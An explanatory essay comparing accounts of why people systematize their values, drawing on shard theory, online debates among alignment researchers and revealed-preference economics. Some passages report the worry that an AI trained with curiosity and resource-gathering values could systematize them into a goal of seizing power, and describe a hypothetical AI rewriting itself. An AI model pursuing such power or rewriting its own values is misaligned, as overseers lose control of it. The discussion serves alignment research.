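# How to tell a general drive for coherent values from a learned habit of systematizing them

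## What does it mean to systematize one's values, and what is in dispute?

Value systematization is a change in what a person cares about, in which a few broad principles replace many separate values. Suppose a woman has two rules, never to lie and never to hurt a friend. A friend shows her the novel he has spent six years writing and asks whether it is any good. It isn't, so she cannot keep both rules. She might follow whichever rule feels stronger at the time. She might add an exception, so that kindness wins when a friend's creative work is concerned and honesty wins everywhere else. Or she might decide that both rules were only ways of looking after people's welfare, and from then on judge any remark by how much good it will do. Only this last response, the move to a single principle, counts as systematizing. There are competing views of why anyone does it. One is that people, and perhaps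 minds in general, have a standing urge to make their values fit together. The other is that people learn to systematize in situations where doing so has benefited them.

A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. In *Value systematization*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2023) lists happiness, freedom, respect and love as the core human values. He distinguishes values from strategies, which people usually drop once they stop being useful, though he concedes that real motives don't fit neatly into these categories. He defines systematization as the process in which an agent learns to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. This can turn a value into a strategy. Ngo's example is a person who values honesty for itself, becomes a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total welfare they produce),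 decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever a lie is useful.

Ngo models the systematizing of values on the way science systematizes beliefs. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behavior as the product of traits that raised genetic fitness. Scientists trade simplicity off against fit with the data. People revising their values have no comparable data, and Ngo thinks they instead trade simplicity off against conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals they already have. Utilitarianism strongly favors simplicity. It gives answers where older rules give none, but its followers must accept conclusions that offend strong intuitions, and Ngo thinks it attracts mainly people who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. In less disturbing cases, a person's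 concern for those nearby can widen to include strangers, or separate worries about rivers, forests and whales can develop into environmentalism. Some conservatism is necessary because, as a commenter on Ngo's post observed, having no values at all would be simplest.

Simplicity is hard to define. Another reader objected that nobody would call general relativity simple. Ngo answered that it should be compared with Newton's mechanics plus the ad hoc corrections that Mercury's orbit required, and said he was considering a different criterion, the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises. Whether the woman's new principle is simple also depends on the criterion. "Do what promotes welfare" is shorter than two rules and a growing list of exceptions, but working out what promotes welfare in a given conversation takes more thought than following either rule.

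### Shard theory

In September 2022 the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory, an account of where human values come from. A shard is an influence on decisions that is learned through past reinforcement and active in some contexts. Reinforcement means strengthening whatever thought or action led to reward.

In their example, a baby happens to get juice into its mouth, and the taste of sugar activates innate reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, such as turning toward the pouch and grasping it, so they come more readily the next time the baby is in a similar scene. After enough repetitions, the baby has a "juice-shard", which has little effect when there is no juice around but strongly influences behavior when a pouch is in view. As the baby's understanding of the world grows, the shard comes to concern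 juice itself more than the sweetness or the reward.

People come to value friendship in the same way, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher. A friend's smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

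An adult has many shards, and several may be active at once. Pope and Turner describe them metaphorically as bidding for plans. An active shard makes the person more likely to settle on the kind of plan that served it before, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind. A baby with one shard for juice and another for playing with adults may waver between the pouch and an interesting face, and the theory doesn't require the wavering to stop. There is no inborn shard for consistency. But reinforcement can strengthen ways of thinking as well as movements, so a person could learn to look for a principle behind her rules much as the baby learned to reach for the pouch. At the end of 2022, the theory still had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given brain or neural network.

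### The dispute

The disagreement is over why the woman with two rules looks for a principle. One explanation is that she has a coherence drive, a standing motive to remove conflict among her values for its own sake, whatever the subject and whether or not doing so has been rewarded before. In that case, the clash over the novel is enough to start her looking, and a clash between any two other values would be too. The other explanation is that she has a learned heuristic, a habit of systematizing that she acquired because it was rewarded and that she uses in situations like those where it was rewarded. Perhaps her parents asked for reasons at the dinner table and were pleased by general ones, or a teacher gave high marks to essays that brought many cases under one rule. If this explanation is right, a woman without such a past could feel the same conflict and leave both rules as they were.

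Ngo's wording leans toward a drive. He writes of an instinct to systematize that is strongest in morality, and of a drive that is weak in other matters, such as taste in food. An early commenter on his post suggested instead that the instinct may belong to modern, educated Westerners, who learned from science to systematize things in general and then applied the habit to their values.

A further comment raised a problem for any drive to systematize. If a mind cares about three things for their own sake, it is unclear why it would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that merely summarizes them. It could use the summary as a quick guide and keep checking it against the originals. For the summary to replace them, the wish to systematize would itself have to be a value, strong enough to outweigh many others combined. Ngo replied that two clashing rules leave the right course undefined, and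 that a capable mind will have ways of noticing and correcting the parts of its thinking that do not make sense. That is a good reason to expect such a mind to settle clashes somehow, but a weaker reason to expect it to adopt a broad principle. The woman could also settle the matter of the novel by making an exception or going with the stronger feeling, and people often do both.

A coherence drive would tend to override separate values in any mind that reflects for long enough, so the mind's present honesty or loyalty would be a poor guide to what it ends up caring about. A learned habit would override separate values only in minds with certain histories. Ngo raised the subject because he worries that an AI with several values learned in training, including curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources, might systematize them into a goal of gaining power over the world. For the same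 reason, he is wary of arguments that use shards to show that the risk from AI is very low, although he expects AI systems to systematize their values less than humans do.

Besides a drive or a habit, compromises among existing shards might make values more coherent, or values might become simpler because a person's picture of the world does. A drive and a habit can also be hard to tell apart from outside, because a habit that proved useful in enough different settings would look much like a drive.

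### Measuring consistency

Researchers cannot directly observe or count a person's values, but they can observe choices, and economists have an exact test of whether a set of choices is consistent. Suppose a shopper goes to market twice and decides between two baskets of fruit.

| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 bananas | Cost of 4 apples and 2 bananas | What the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples 1, bananas 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 apples and 4 bananas |
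| Apples 2, bananas 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 apples and 2 bananas |

On the first trip, the shopper pays 10 for the banana-heavy basket when the apple-heavy one would have cost 8. She could have bought the apple-heavy basket and had money left over for more fruit, so she must like the banana-heavy one better. On the second trip, she pays 10 for the apple-heavy basket when the banana-heavy one would have cost 8, so by the same reasoning she must like the apple-heavy one better. If her tastes have stayed the same and she always prefers more fruit to less, the two purchases are inconsistent.

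The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to any number of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the standard definition. A basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost the same or less, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. GARP rules out every cycle in which basket 1 is revealed preferred to basket 2, basket 2 to basket 3, and so on to a last basket that is strictly revealed preferred to basket 1. The longer cycles matter because three or more purchases can form a cycle even when no two of them conflict directly.

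Anyone who ranks baskets by a fixed score, with more fruit always scoring higher, will pass GARP. In a forbidden cycle, basket 1 would have to score at least as high as basket 2, and so on to the last basket, which would have to score higher than basket 1. Basket 1 would then score higher than itself, which is impossible. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that whenever a finite set of purchases passes GARP, some well-behaved score accounts for all of them. The assumption that more is better is necessary because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any purchases would otherwise fit a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets.

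An inconsistent shopper is also open to exploitation through a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her poorer for certain. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, work through the fruit example with half the quantities. In the version above, a trader sells the shopper the banana-heavy basket for 10 on the first trip and buys the apple-heavy one at the market for 8. On the second trip he sells her the apple-heavy basket for 10 and replaces the banana-heavy one for 8. He ends with the same fruit he started with and 4 more in cash, while she has paid 20 for fruit that would have cost her 16 if she had bought each basket on the other trip. A trader could also make money overall from a consistent shopper. Lanier and colleagues imagine one who buys more of everything in a festive season, when prices are high. The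 trader would lose in one round and gain more in the other, yet one stable ranking explains her purchases and she passes GARP. A shopper fails GARP only if a trader could pump her for a gain in every round.

Ordinary shoppers do violate GARP, but mostly by a little. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, examined two years of supermarket scanner records from 494 American households and found that 396 violated it at least once. A trader could typically have extracted about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 of an average monthly bill of $213, and errors in the recorded prices could have produced violations of that size. Counting how many households violate GARP is therefore not very informative without measuring how severe the violations are.

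A simpler demonstration is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose the safer bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and the long shot a 10% chance of winning $90. A person picks the safer bet, yet values it at $8 and the long shot at $12. A trader could sell her the long shot for $12, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $8, leaving her with no bet and $4 less. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people who had chosen the safer kind of bet often put the higher price on the long shot. They attributed this to people setting a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, which they don't do when choosing between bets.

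### Consistent choices and systematized values

People can make consistent choices without having systematized their values. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war when bombing civilians would shorten it and spare a larger number of soldiers. Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers, under two descriptions of who had supported the war. Most people (71%) chose at least one compromise that sacrificed some civilians to save some soldiers, a choice that fits neither "never harm bystanders" nor "save the most lives". Even so, when the story made both soldiers and civilians unwilling participants, 59% of those who compromised got through all 21 versions without violating the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a standard test of consistent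 choice. Someone answering at random would typically have violated it 61 times.

Guzmán and colleagues favor the explanation that a mental system weighs the competing goods afresh in each situation, without conscious reasoning or a master principle. The weights changed with the story. In a ranking fitted to the average answers, where 0.5 would mean equal concern, civilians had a weight of 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had backed the war. Other mechanisms might produce the same pattern, but the result shows that people can keep two values and trade one against the other consistently. The woman with the novelist friend could likewise give honesty and kindness fixed weights and never contradict herself.

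Afriat's theorem implies that any purchases that pass GARP fit a single score, so the existence of a score is no evidence that the shopper has a single principle in mind. In a later post, *well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, Ngo also describes coherence in terms of behavior, as the extent to which an agent acts as if its goals and beliefs were consistent. He notes that a group can reach it through tight control from the top as well as through willing cooperation. A convinced utilitarian, who does have a single principle in mind, can still fail GARP by misjudging consequences or losing concentration halfway through the questions.

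Evidence about consistency therefore bears on the dispute only indirectly. People whose choices become more consistent may have found a broader principle, or they may have become better at weighing the values they already had. For example, someone who learns to lower her price for the long shot has removed a contradiction without coming to care about anything new.

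## How do the rival accounts explain reflection?

Suppose the woman with the novelist friend thinks over the clash between honesty and kindness, and a month later she is judging her remarks by how much good they do. At least four processes could have brought her there. The clash may have triggered a drive for coherence. A learned heuristic may have led her to look for a principle. On the bargaining account, her existing values settled into a compromise because each gained by it. On the by-product account, she began to think about people's lives in broader terms for unrelated reasons, and her values became simpler as her picture of the world did. AI safety researchers worked out most of these ideas in blog posts and comments, largely in 2022 and 2023. Their arguments rest on proposed mechanisms and thought experiments, with very little data.

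### A drive for coherence

Ngo's case for a drive starts from the gaps in ordinary values. Rules clash, and people often have no clear idea of what even a single rule covers. In the comments on *Value systematization*, he compares this with biology before Darwin. People had noticed that organisms seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but the idea was vague and mixed up with theology. Those who learned Darwin's theory saw that the old idea had never quite made sense, and their concept of fitness changed. The woman may likewise find that she never had a settled idea of what counts as a lie. She may not know, for example, whether it is honest to praise the one chapter she liked and keep quiet about the rest. She can go on caring about honesty as before and put up with not knowing what it requires, or she can adopt a simpler value and accept that her idea of honesty will change. Ngo expects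 capable minds, which can notice such muddles, to be drawn to the simpler value.

Later in the exchange, Ngo specifies that an agent will systematize its values to the extent that it values simplicity, which he thinks most agents do strongly. It will also do so to the extent that its picture of the world is incomplete, as every agent's is, and it wants definite preferences over a wide range of situations. Ngo's explanation counts as a coherence-drive account because a wish for simplicity or definiteness concerns a person's values as a whole, whatever they are about.

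Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, asked why an undefined case needs fixing when people can just go with the stronger feeling. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who became Ngo's main opponent in the thread, similarly argued that when two rules clash, people who live by strict rules hesitate but still act, as though they had scored each option under both rules and picked the one with the higher total. Ngo thought this was wrong about such people, because their views are often inconsistent. For example, they may believe that it is right to pull the lever in a trolley problem (where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several), that it is wrong to push someone onto the tracks, and that there is no moral difference between using a lever and using one's hands.

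Ruthenis replied that any rule can still be turned into scores. The rule can be treated as a forecast of how likely the person is to do each thing, with each option's score being the logarithm of its probability. If the rule against lying makes the woman nine times as likely to tell the truth as to lie, truth scores higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. A rule about kindness yields its own scores, and the two sets can be added. Ngo answered that this only moves the gap into the probabilities, which contain many numbers that nothing has fixed. In the small region where two rules clash, slight changes in those numbers can reverse the answer. That seems right, but it shows only that the woman's values don't settle the case. Dai was asking whether she experiences an unsettled case as a fault to correct, which is a question about psychology that the mathematics doesn't address.

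Even a mind that corrects itself may only add exceptions to its rules. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, compared this to chess, where a beginner learns fixed values for the pieces and an expert learns so many exceptions that the original principles are no longer rigid. If moral judgment is a similar skill, practice should make it more detailed and harder to put into words.

Ruthenis had himself once proposed a stronger drive than Ngo's, and explained how a mind could come to have one. In his account, evolution or AI training favors minds that achieve some objective. At first, a mind has only reflexes, each of which serves the objective in a particular setting. When it becomes able to reason and plan, it needs a goal, but it may have no concept of the objective, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genetic fitness. Its best evidence about the objective is its whole collection of reflexes,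 so evolution or training would favor minds with an overriding urge to work out what all their reflexes are for and then pursue that.

In Ruthenis's example, a person camping in a forest at night hears a crunching sound and is suddenly alert. On reflection, she can put the reflex into words (beware of sounds like that at night) and then identify the goal behind it, keeping predators from surprising her. The goal is more useful than the reflex because it also lets her choose a campsite away from a noisy waterfall, teach her child what to listen for, and watch for movement in the grass. She can then do the same with her goals. Avoiding ambushes and escaping from fights she can't win are both ways of staying alive. Staying alive, making her family happy and gathering resources for the tribe all contribute to human prosperity. Ruthenis thought this process would continue until it had taken in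 everything she cared about, though he allowed that some values would never merge, so that a mind that liked both diamonds and ice cream would have to decide how much of one was worth how much of the other.

When he commented on Ngo's post, Ruthenis still found this story plausible but thought it convoluted and unnecessary. The clearest cases of systematizing come from people deliberately doing moral philosophy, which has little to do with blind training. He had also come to doubt the motive, and asked why a mind that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that summarizes them. He thought that moving the old values further would require a stronger wish for simplicity.

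Ngo's point about vagueness partly answers this. If the old values were never well defined, a mind that replaces them may be giving up less than it seems. But this answer works better for a value's borderline cases than for its clear ones. The woman may be unsure whether selective praise is honest, but she knows that calling a bad novel wonderful would be a lie. If she becomes willing to tell that lie whenever it helps, she has given up something definite, and the explanation still has to include a motive strong enough to make her give it up.

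### Bargaining among existing values

The bargaining account explains reflection without assuming that anyone wants coherence for its own sake. Pope describes moral philosophy as a negotiation between a person's old shards and a possible new one. It begins when she faces questions that her existing values don't help her answer well, such as which charity to support or what to say about the strange cases in an ethics class. She tries out utilitarianism, which gives clear answers. But it also applies to stealing and killing, which her old values already handle, and those values would lose their influence if she adopted it without limits. She therefore looks for familiar situations in which the new principle departs sharply from her old judgments. When she finds one, she can change the principle to agree with those judgments, restrict it so that it no longer applies there, or reject it if neither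 repair works. Pope thinks something similar would happen in many systems trained by reinforcement, human or not, because they would all need some way to manage internal conflict.

This treatment would change the woman's welfare principle considerably. She can use it to decide what to say about the novel, but she might then ask whether it would let her lie to a friend about money she owes him. If the idea repels her, she may limit the principle to words of encouragement. She would then keep her old honesty nearly intact and apply the principle only in a small class of hard cases, which is closer to making an exception than to becoming a utilitarian. Ngo accepts that systematizing can be described as negotiation among shards, but he stresses that the resulting coalition may leave some of them with almost no power. Pope's search for conflicts protects against that only to the extent that the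 person thinks of the right cases.

Some coherence could develop with much less thought. Pope and Turner expect reinforcement to make a baby waver less between juice and a friendly adult. A baby who keeps turning from one to the other gets neither, so reward should favor plans that last long enough to reach something. This makes behavior coherent over a few seconds without requiring the baby to have any general ranking of juice and company.

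Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), part of the *Shard Theory* series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), takes bargaining much further. It tells a hypothetical story about developers who reward an AI for approaching diamonds, though Turner expects many of the details to be wrong. The AI develops a shard for acquiring diamonds, which is active in most situations, and another for looking at them, which is active only when some are nearby. It also develops shards for power, games and human approval. Sometimes it goes to look at a nearby diamond and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. Acquiring the 100 first and looking at the nearby diamond afterward would have been a Pareto improvement, meaning better by one shard and no worse by the other. Once the AI understands its shards well enough to predict these losses, and can rewrite itself, it has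 good reason to adopt a single policy for all situations. Turner calls this step a "values handshake". It leaves the AI with one stable way of scoring outcomes, without the AI ever needing a desire to be coherent.

But the developers in the story also train the AI toward consistency directly. They offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. Some of its later single-mindedness is therefore a learned habit. The handshake also includes only the shards active at the time, so a value that matters in rare situations may not affect the result.

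Pope has since become more doubtful about how far bargaining can go. In an interview for AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, he said he used to think shards would make every beneficial trade available to them and take out every worthwhile form of insurance. He now thinks this would take far too much computation. To give the right weight to a shard that is active only in certain situations, a mind would have to predict how often those situations will come up. Any mistake in the prediction would distort the weights, and the number of possible situations is probably exponentially large.

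The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, mentioned people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they will want them when they see them. Pope thought this was how a person with shards should behave. Someone who put a fixed value on cookies and another on fitness would weigh the two and have no reason to hide the packet. The person who hides it does so to keep the desire for cookies from ever becoming active. This arrangement is stable, but it is hardly a compromise, since it does nothing to satisfy that desire.

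Even when a compromise is worth reaching, we may not be able to predict it from the account. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, raised this objection to the diamond story, arguing that the outcome depends heavily on how a mind settles its conflicts. People probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, yet they can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices the discrepancy might decide to care about distant victims as much as nearby ones, or about nearby victims as little as distant ones. The outcome doesn't depend only on the strength of each feeling, either. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may survive reflection while the enjoyment does not.

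Turner replied that a mind evaluates any proposed change using the values it has at the time. An AI that decides mostly on the basis of diamonds will reject new values that it expects to produce no diamonds. The pleasure in mocking a rival group is vulnerable because it directly opposes other strong values that are active when the person reflects. Many values don't oppose each other this way. An AI that wanted both diamonds and staples would face competition only over materials, and it might use a different kind of comet for each. Turner still considered Soares's worry legitimate. His reply gives some idea of which values are at risk, but it doesn't settle the bomb case, where a person could defend either conclusion with values that are active while he thinks about it.

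A reader of the exchange suggested treating reflection as a situation like any other, in which training can reward some conclusions and not others. If so, which values survive reflection depends partly on what the person or AI has learned to conclude when reflecting, and the bargaining account starts to resemble the learned-heuristic account.

Another critic complained that shard theory doesn't explain how reflexes turn into a rational agent. It begins with reflexes, such as approaching a nearby diamond, and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate like rational agents. The theory was supposed to explain how such an agent develops, but it seems to raise the same question again for each shard. Pope and Turner describe some early steps. A baby who happens to turn around and finds juice will learn to turn around whenever she believes there is juice behind her. Later, she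 may learn to make any movement that she predicts will bring a juice pouch into view, which is a crude form of planning. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap after that and said he had been working on pseudocode for how shards might plan reflectively.

Ruthenis doubted that shards could negotiate at all. In his view, they have no common format that would let one register what another is aiming at. Two shards might always activate together, or one might suppress the other, but past reward would have created those links, and only further reward could change them. This objection is weaker if the whole person does the negotiating. When the woman tests her new principle against the case of the unpaid debt, she compares the answers herself, and her shards need only push her toward one or the other. But then the account no longer explains why she makes the comparison, which might well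 be a learned habit.

### A learned habit

Sotala suggested that people picked up the habit of systematizing from science and then extended it to their values. The habit is useful in science because looking for a general rule behind scattered observations often leads to better predictions. Sotala found it ironic that, by Ngo's own definitions, extending the habit to morality would be an example of systematizing beliefs, since the person has come to see values as a special case of things that can be systematized.

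The reward could also be social. Sotala cited the writer David Chapman, who argues that people in traditional cultures follow customs without a chain of reasons. In his account, when modern critics demanded reasons, fundamentalist movements became modern in that respect by building systems of justification. Sotala also cited interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which students gave moral justifications more readily than working-class adults did.

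Dai offered several reasons why people might simplify their values, and some of them don involve a habit. People who want to reason explicitly about their values have to put them into words or symbols, and the result has to be simple because human symbolic reasoning is limited. This would affect anyone who reasoned that way, whatever they had been rewarded for. Other suggestions depend on what other people reward. Moral philosophers may be competing for status by proposing simple theories that fit many common intuitions. In everyday life, people compete to show that they have the values their community approves of, which is easier when the values are simple enough for others to recognize. Dai's last suggestion, which resembles Sotala's, is that people may carry over a preference for simplicity from beliefs, where it works very well, to values, where it may not.

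In 2011, Dai had already proposed a rule of thumb that people might be following. When most of their intuitions about related cases fit a pattern, they treat the few that don't as errors and replace them with whatever the pattern implies. This makes sense in geometry. If a person's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger usually match the calculated areas, she should correct the guesses that don't. In morality, the same rule would lead a woman who notices that most of her judgments track people's welfare to dismiss her dislike of white lies as a mistake.

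This rule avoids Ruthenis's worry about the strength of the motive. A person can give up a bad guess about area without a powerful desire for geometric consistency. Likewise, the woman's wish for a principle doesn't have to be stronger than her honesty if she has come to regard her scruples as errors. The rule may also explain why thoughtful people end up with different principles. Dai suggested that they may start with different intuitions, or adopt the first theory that fits well enough and then revise the rest of their intuitions to suit it.

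A skeptical reader doubted that people who adopt a simple morality change very much. He thought they profess simple principles because these help them argue with opponents and win allies, while they continue to act for their old, complicated reasons. As evidence, he pointed out that every simple moral system recommends extreme behavior if followed to its conclusions, and its supporters don't behave that way. Dai answered that their intuitions and actions do shift toward the system, even if they don't follow it all the way. The skeptic agreed, but thought the shift was small and that people often choose a morality to justify what they already wanted to do. If he is right, much apparent systematizing is a habit of speech. For example, a woman who talks like a utilitarian but still can't bring herself to tell a white lie hasn't come to treat honesty as just a means to good outcomes.

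Filan gave Pope his own veganism as an example of a principle that clearly affects conduct, since it determines what he orders from a menu. Pope tentatively suggested that people have a "learned preference for symmetry" in their beliefs, which leads some to extend moral concern to fish and other animals. He thought Filan was unusual in letting such reasoning change what he eats.

A preference of this kind might not need continued praise from other people. Pope borrowed the researcher Steve Byrnes's idea that parts of the brain learn to assess a person's thoughts and reward them directly, whatever she does outwardly. Someone whose teachers praised tidy arguments could then find it rewarding to tidy one up in private, on a subject no teacher ever raised. She would then have something close to a standing motive, and only her history would show that she had learned it. Filan wondered whether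 enough of these learned assessments would make a person's behavior fit a single score. Pope thought any such score would be extremely complicated, because so many influences would have gone into it. A taste for symmetry could therefore tidy parts of a person's values without reducing them all to one principle.

### A by-product of broader thinking

After giving up the idea of a built-in drive, Ruthenis proposed that values become simpler because people think about the world at several levels of detail. They can think about individuals, social groups, countries or civilization, and each level has fewer parts than the one below. To plan at a higher level, a person has to translate what she cares about into the terms of that level. Under his rule for doing this, the value of a broad state of affairs is the average value of the detailed situations it might consist of, weighted by how likely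 each is given the broad state.

Suppose a man cares only about the happiness of Alice and Bob, and counts each of them as 1 when happy and 0 otherwise. If each has an 80% chance of being happy in a strong economy and a 50% chance in a weak one, the strong economy is worth 1.6 to him and the weak one 1.0. He now has a reason to support good economic policy, but only for their sake. His list of values gets shorter at more abstract levels, because many details at one level correspond to a single item at the next. Alice and Bob become "people", and the highest level may have just one item, such as human flourishing.

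An ideal reasoner would use these translations as shortcuts and remember what they were for, but humans forget, according to Ruthenis. The more often someone reasons about large groups, the more she comes to care about the large-scale goal itself, so a person who began with particular rules and attachments can drift into utilitarianism. The same process can also narrow a person's values. Ngo had described people who start out wanting to do good in general and gradually come to care mainly about one cause, and Ruthenis attributes this change to the time they spend thinking at a more detailed level. His account doesn't require people to want simplicity or coherence.

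Ngo objected that Ruthenis assumed the original values would survive the move to a higher level unchanged. Students who acquire strong political convictions, for example, often feel differently about friends who disagree with them. Ruthenis conceded that people are a messy example and used a machine instead. If someone wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, learning what the gear does for the whole machine gives her no reason to want a different speed. Ngo replied that her wish might still change. As the gear wears down, she has to decide what counts as the same gear, and she may find it simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston. Ruthenis regarded this as learning what she had valued all along. In other cases, he thought, the person is only correcting a factual mistake, as when someone about to send money to a friend discovers she has the wrong account number.

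Ngo and Ruthenis agreed that a mind that understood the world perfectly and loved only Alice and Bob would pursue everyone else's welfare purely as a means to theirs. Ngo then asked why the shortcuts people use to serve their values don't remain shortcuts. He accepted that forgetting is probably part of the reason, but thought the main reason was that broader values are better defined. He added that a stored shortcut could be more complicated than the value it serves, or apply to fewer situations, so forgetting alone might not make anyone's values simpler. Ruthenis answered that shortcuts taken from a higher level would almost always be simpler, because the higher level itself is simpler. He granted that Ngo's process is real but considered it less important, because it depends on a strong preference for simplicity, which he wasn't convinced humans have.

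Ruthenis's account assumes less than Ngo's, and it explains gradual, unnoticed drift well. It is less able to explain why a utilitarian would accept a conclusion that she knows conflicts with her older intuitions. She hasn't forgotten those intuitions, and reminding her of them won't change her mind. Something else must have led her to overrule them, perhaps a wish for simplicity or the habit of treating intuitions that don't fit as errors.

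Another commenter thought that there is no special process of systematizing, and that the brain is always adjusting a hierarchy of predictions and goals. For example, the sensation of cold leads up to a general need to stay warm, which leads down to particular plans about clothing. Ngo replied that this leaves out the fact that some people systematize their values far more than others of similar intelligence. Ruthenis can explain some of that variation by how much time people spend thinking on a large scale. If systematizing is a learned habit, the variation would come from people's different histories of reward. A drive could also vary in strength from person to person.

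Shard theory describes how values form and is compatible with more than one account of how they change afterward. Pope has described both negotiation among shards and a learned preference for symmetry. An experiment showing that people have no general urge toward coherence would be strong evidence against the coherence drive, but bargaining and the by-product account could both still be true. Evidence for the learned heuristic would have to connect the habit to the rewards that produced it.

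## What would each account lead us to observe?

A common complaint about shard theory is that it predicts too little. Ruthenis's example was the human wish for consistent decisions. People don't want to keep changing their minds about which career to pursue or whom to marry. They try to work out what they want and stick to it, and even people who expect to change their minds keep money and options in reserve for their future selves. Ruthenis thought shard theory could account for this only with added structure, and that adding enough would turn it into his own model.

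Someone replied that people struggle to be consistent, so evolution probably didn't optimize them strongly for it. Ideas about how to decide consistently may instead have spread because they were useful. Ruthenis roughly agreed. This weakens his example, because a wish for consistency that people pick up from their culture is at least partly learned.

Shard theory can also explain steady careers more directly. Someone who changes jobs every few months never gets far enough in any of them to earn much, so reinforcement should favor longer plans, as it does for the wavering baby. But this explanation comes after the fact. If most people drifted happily from job to job, a shard theorist could say that novelty had rewarded them for drifting. To make a real prediction, the theorist would have to start from what had rewarded a particular person and say how that person will behave next.

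When a reader of Pope and Turner's original post asked for predictions that an experiment could falsify, the shard theorists answered that the best way to test the theory was to test its assumptions. The theory would fail if the brain didn't learn by reinforcement, and it would explain much less if evolution had equipped the brain with many specialized modules. Experiments on people's values are harder to interpret, because shards depend sensitively on past rewards and on what the person believed about them. For example, what someone learns from being handed a banana depends on why she thinks she got it. The theory allows many arrangements of values, given suitable histories. The shard theorists saw this as a strength, since people do have a wide range of values. Pope made a similar point on AXRP, arguing that some humans are evil, so a theory that ruled out evil values would be wrong about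 humans.

This is a fair defense of a theory about how values form. A theory of how children learn language shouldn't predict that all children will speak Portuguese, only that those who grow up among Portuguese speakers will. But testing the assumptions does little to explain why people systematize. A brain that learns by reinforcement could also have an inborn drive for coherence, just as it has inborn reflexes, so proof that the brain learns this way wouldn't rule out either explanation.

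The shard theorists argued that their theory does constrain what we should expect to observe. In obedience experiments, people follow cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, and nobody could get the same result by showing them a blue painting or a dog. According to shard theory, the man activates habits of deference that past rewards strengthened in similar situations. If ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas, that would count against the theory. This is a real prediction, but almost any theory of human behavior would make it, and the shard theorists assumed the participants' histories without measuring them.

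Turner has conceded that shard theory can't yet make precise predictions. One of his informal predictions is that an AI trained on mazes will learn several habits suited to different contexts, and Pope described an experiment that fits it. Researchers trained an AI on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the AI still went to the upper right. Turner's group examined the AI more closely and found that it headed for the cheese if the cheese was nearby and for the upper right otherwise. These researchers knew exactly what the training had rewarded, which psychologists rarely know about the people they study.

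### Predictions for people

Shard theory alone therefore predicts little about who will systematize. The learned-heuristic account predicts more because it adds a claim about which rewards produced the habit. The table compares its predictions with those of the other three accounts. It treats the process each account proposes as the main reason a person systematizes, although several could operate at once.

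| Circumstance | Coherence drive | Learned heuristic | Bargaining | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Appears without past rewards for systematizing | Appears mainly in people whose systematizing has brought rewards | Depends on which values the person has acquired | Depends on how broadly the person has learned to think |
| New domains | Any clash of values can trigger it | Spreads first to domains like the original one | Appears where the clashing values can all gain | Follows broader thinking into new subjects |
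| Incentives | Happens without pay, though pay may add effort | Repeated rewards strengthen it | Increases when conflict costs existing values more | Little effect unless they change the person's picture of the world |
| Cognitive load | The person feels the conflict but resolves it less often | Old habits survive better than new ones | Fewer compromises, because they take thought | Little immediate effect |
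| No one watching | Continues | Weakens if approval was the only reward | Continues, but the wish for approval has less say | Continues |
| Systematizing becomes costly | The person accepts some loss for the sake of coherence | Continues for a while, then weakens | Stops when existing values lose by it | Continues if the person doesn't notice the change |
| Rewards stop | No fading | Fades, perhaps slowly | Lasts as long as the compromise is useful | Lasts as long as the broader outlook does |

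A drive and a learned habit differ most in the rows on training history, new domains and the end of rewards. Cognitive load is less useful. A busy person with a strong drive may have no attention to spare for finding a principle, and a busy person with a weak habit may not look for one, so both will systematize less. Paying people to be consistent could work on almost any account, so it would be more informative to stop paying them or to test them on a subject for which nobody paid them.

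The row on costs also needs careful reading, because a drive doesn't have to outweigh everything else. Hungry people, for example, turn down food that is too expensive. Suppose the woman with the novelist friend finds that her welfare principle would require her to end the friendship. On the bargaining account, she should drop or restrict the principle, because it no longer serves her existing values. A coherence drive would give her a reason to accept the loss. But if she keeps the friend and abandons the principle, we learn only that any such drive she has is weaker than her attachment to her friend.

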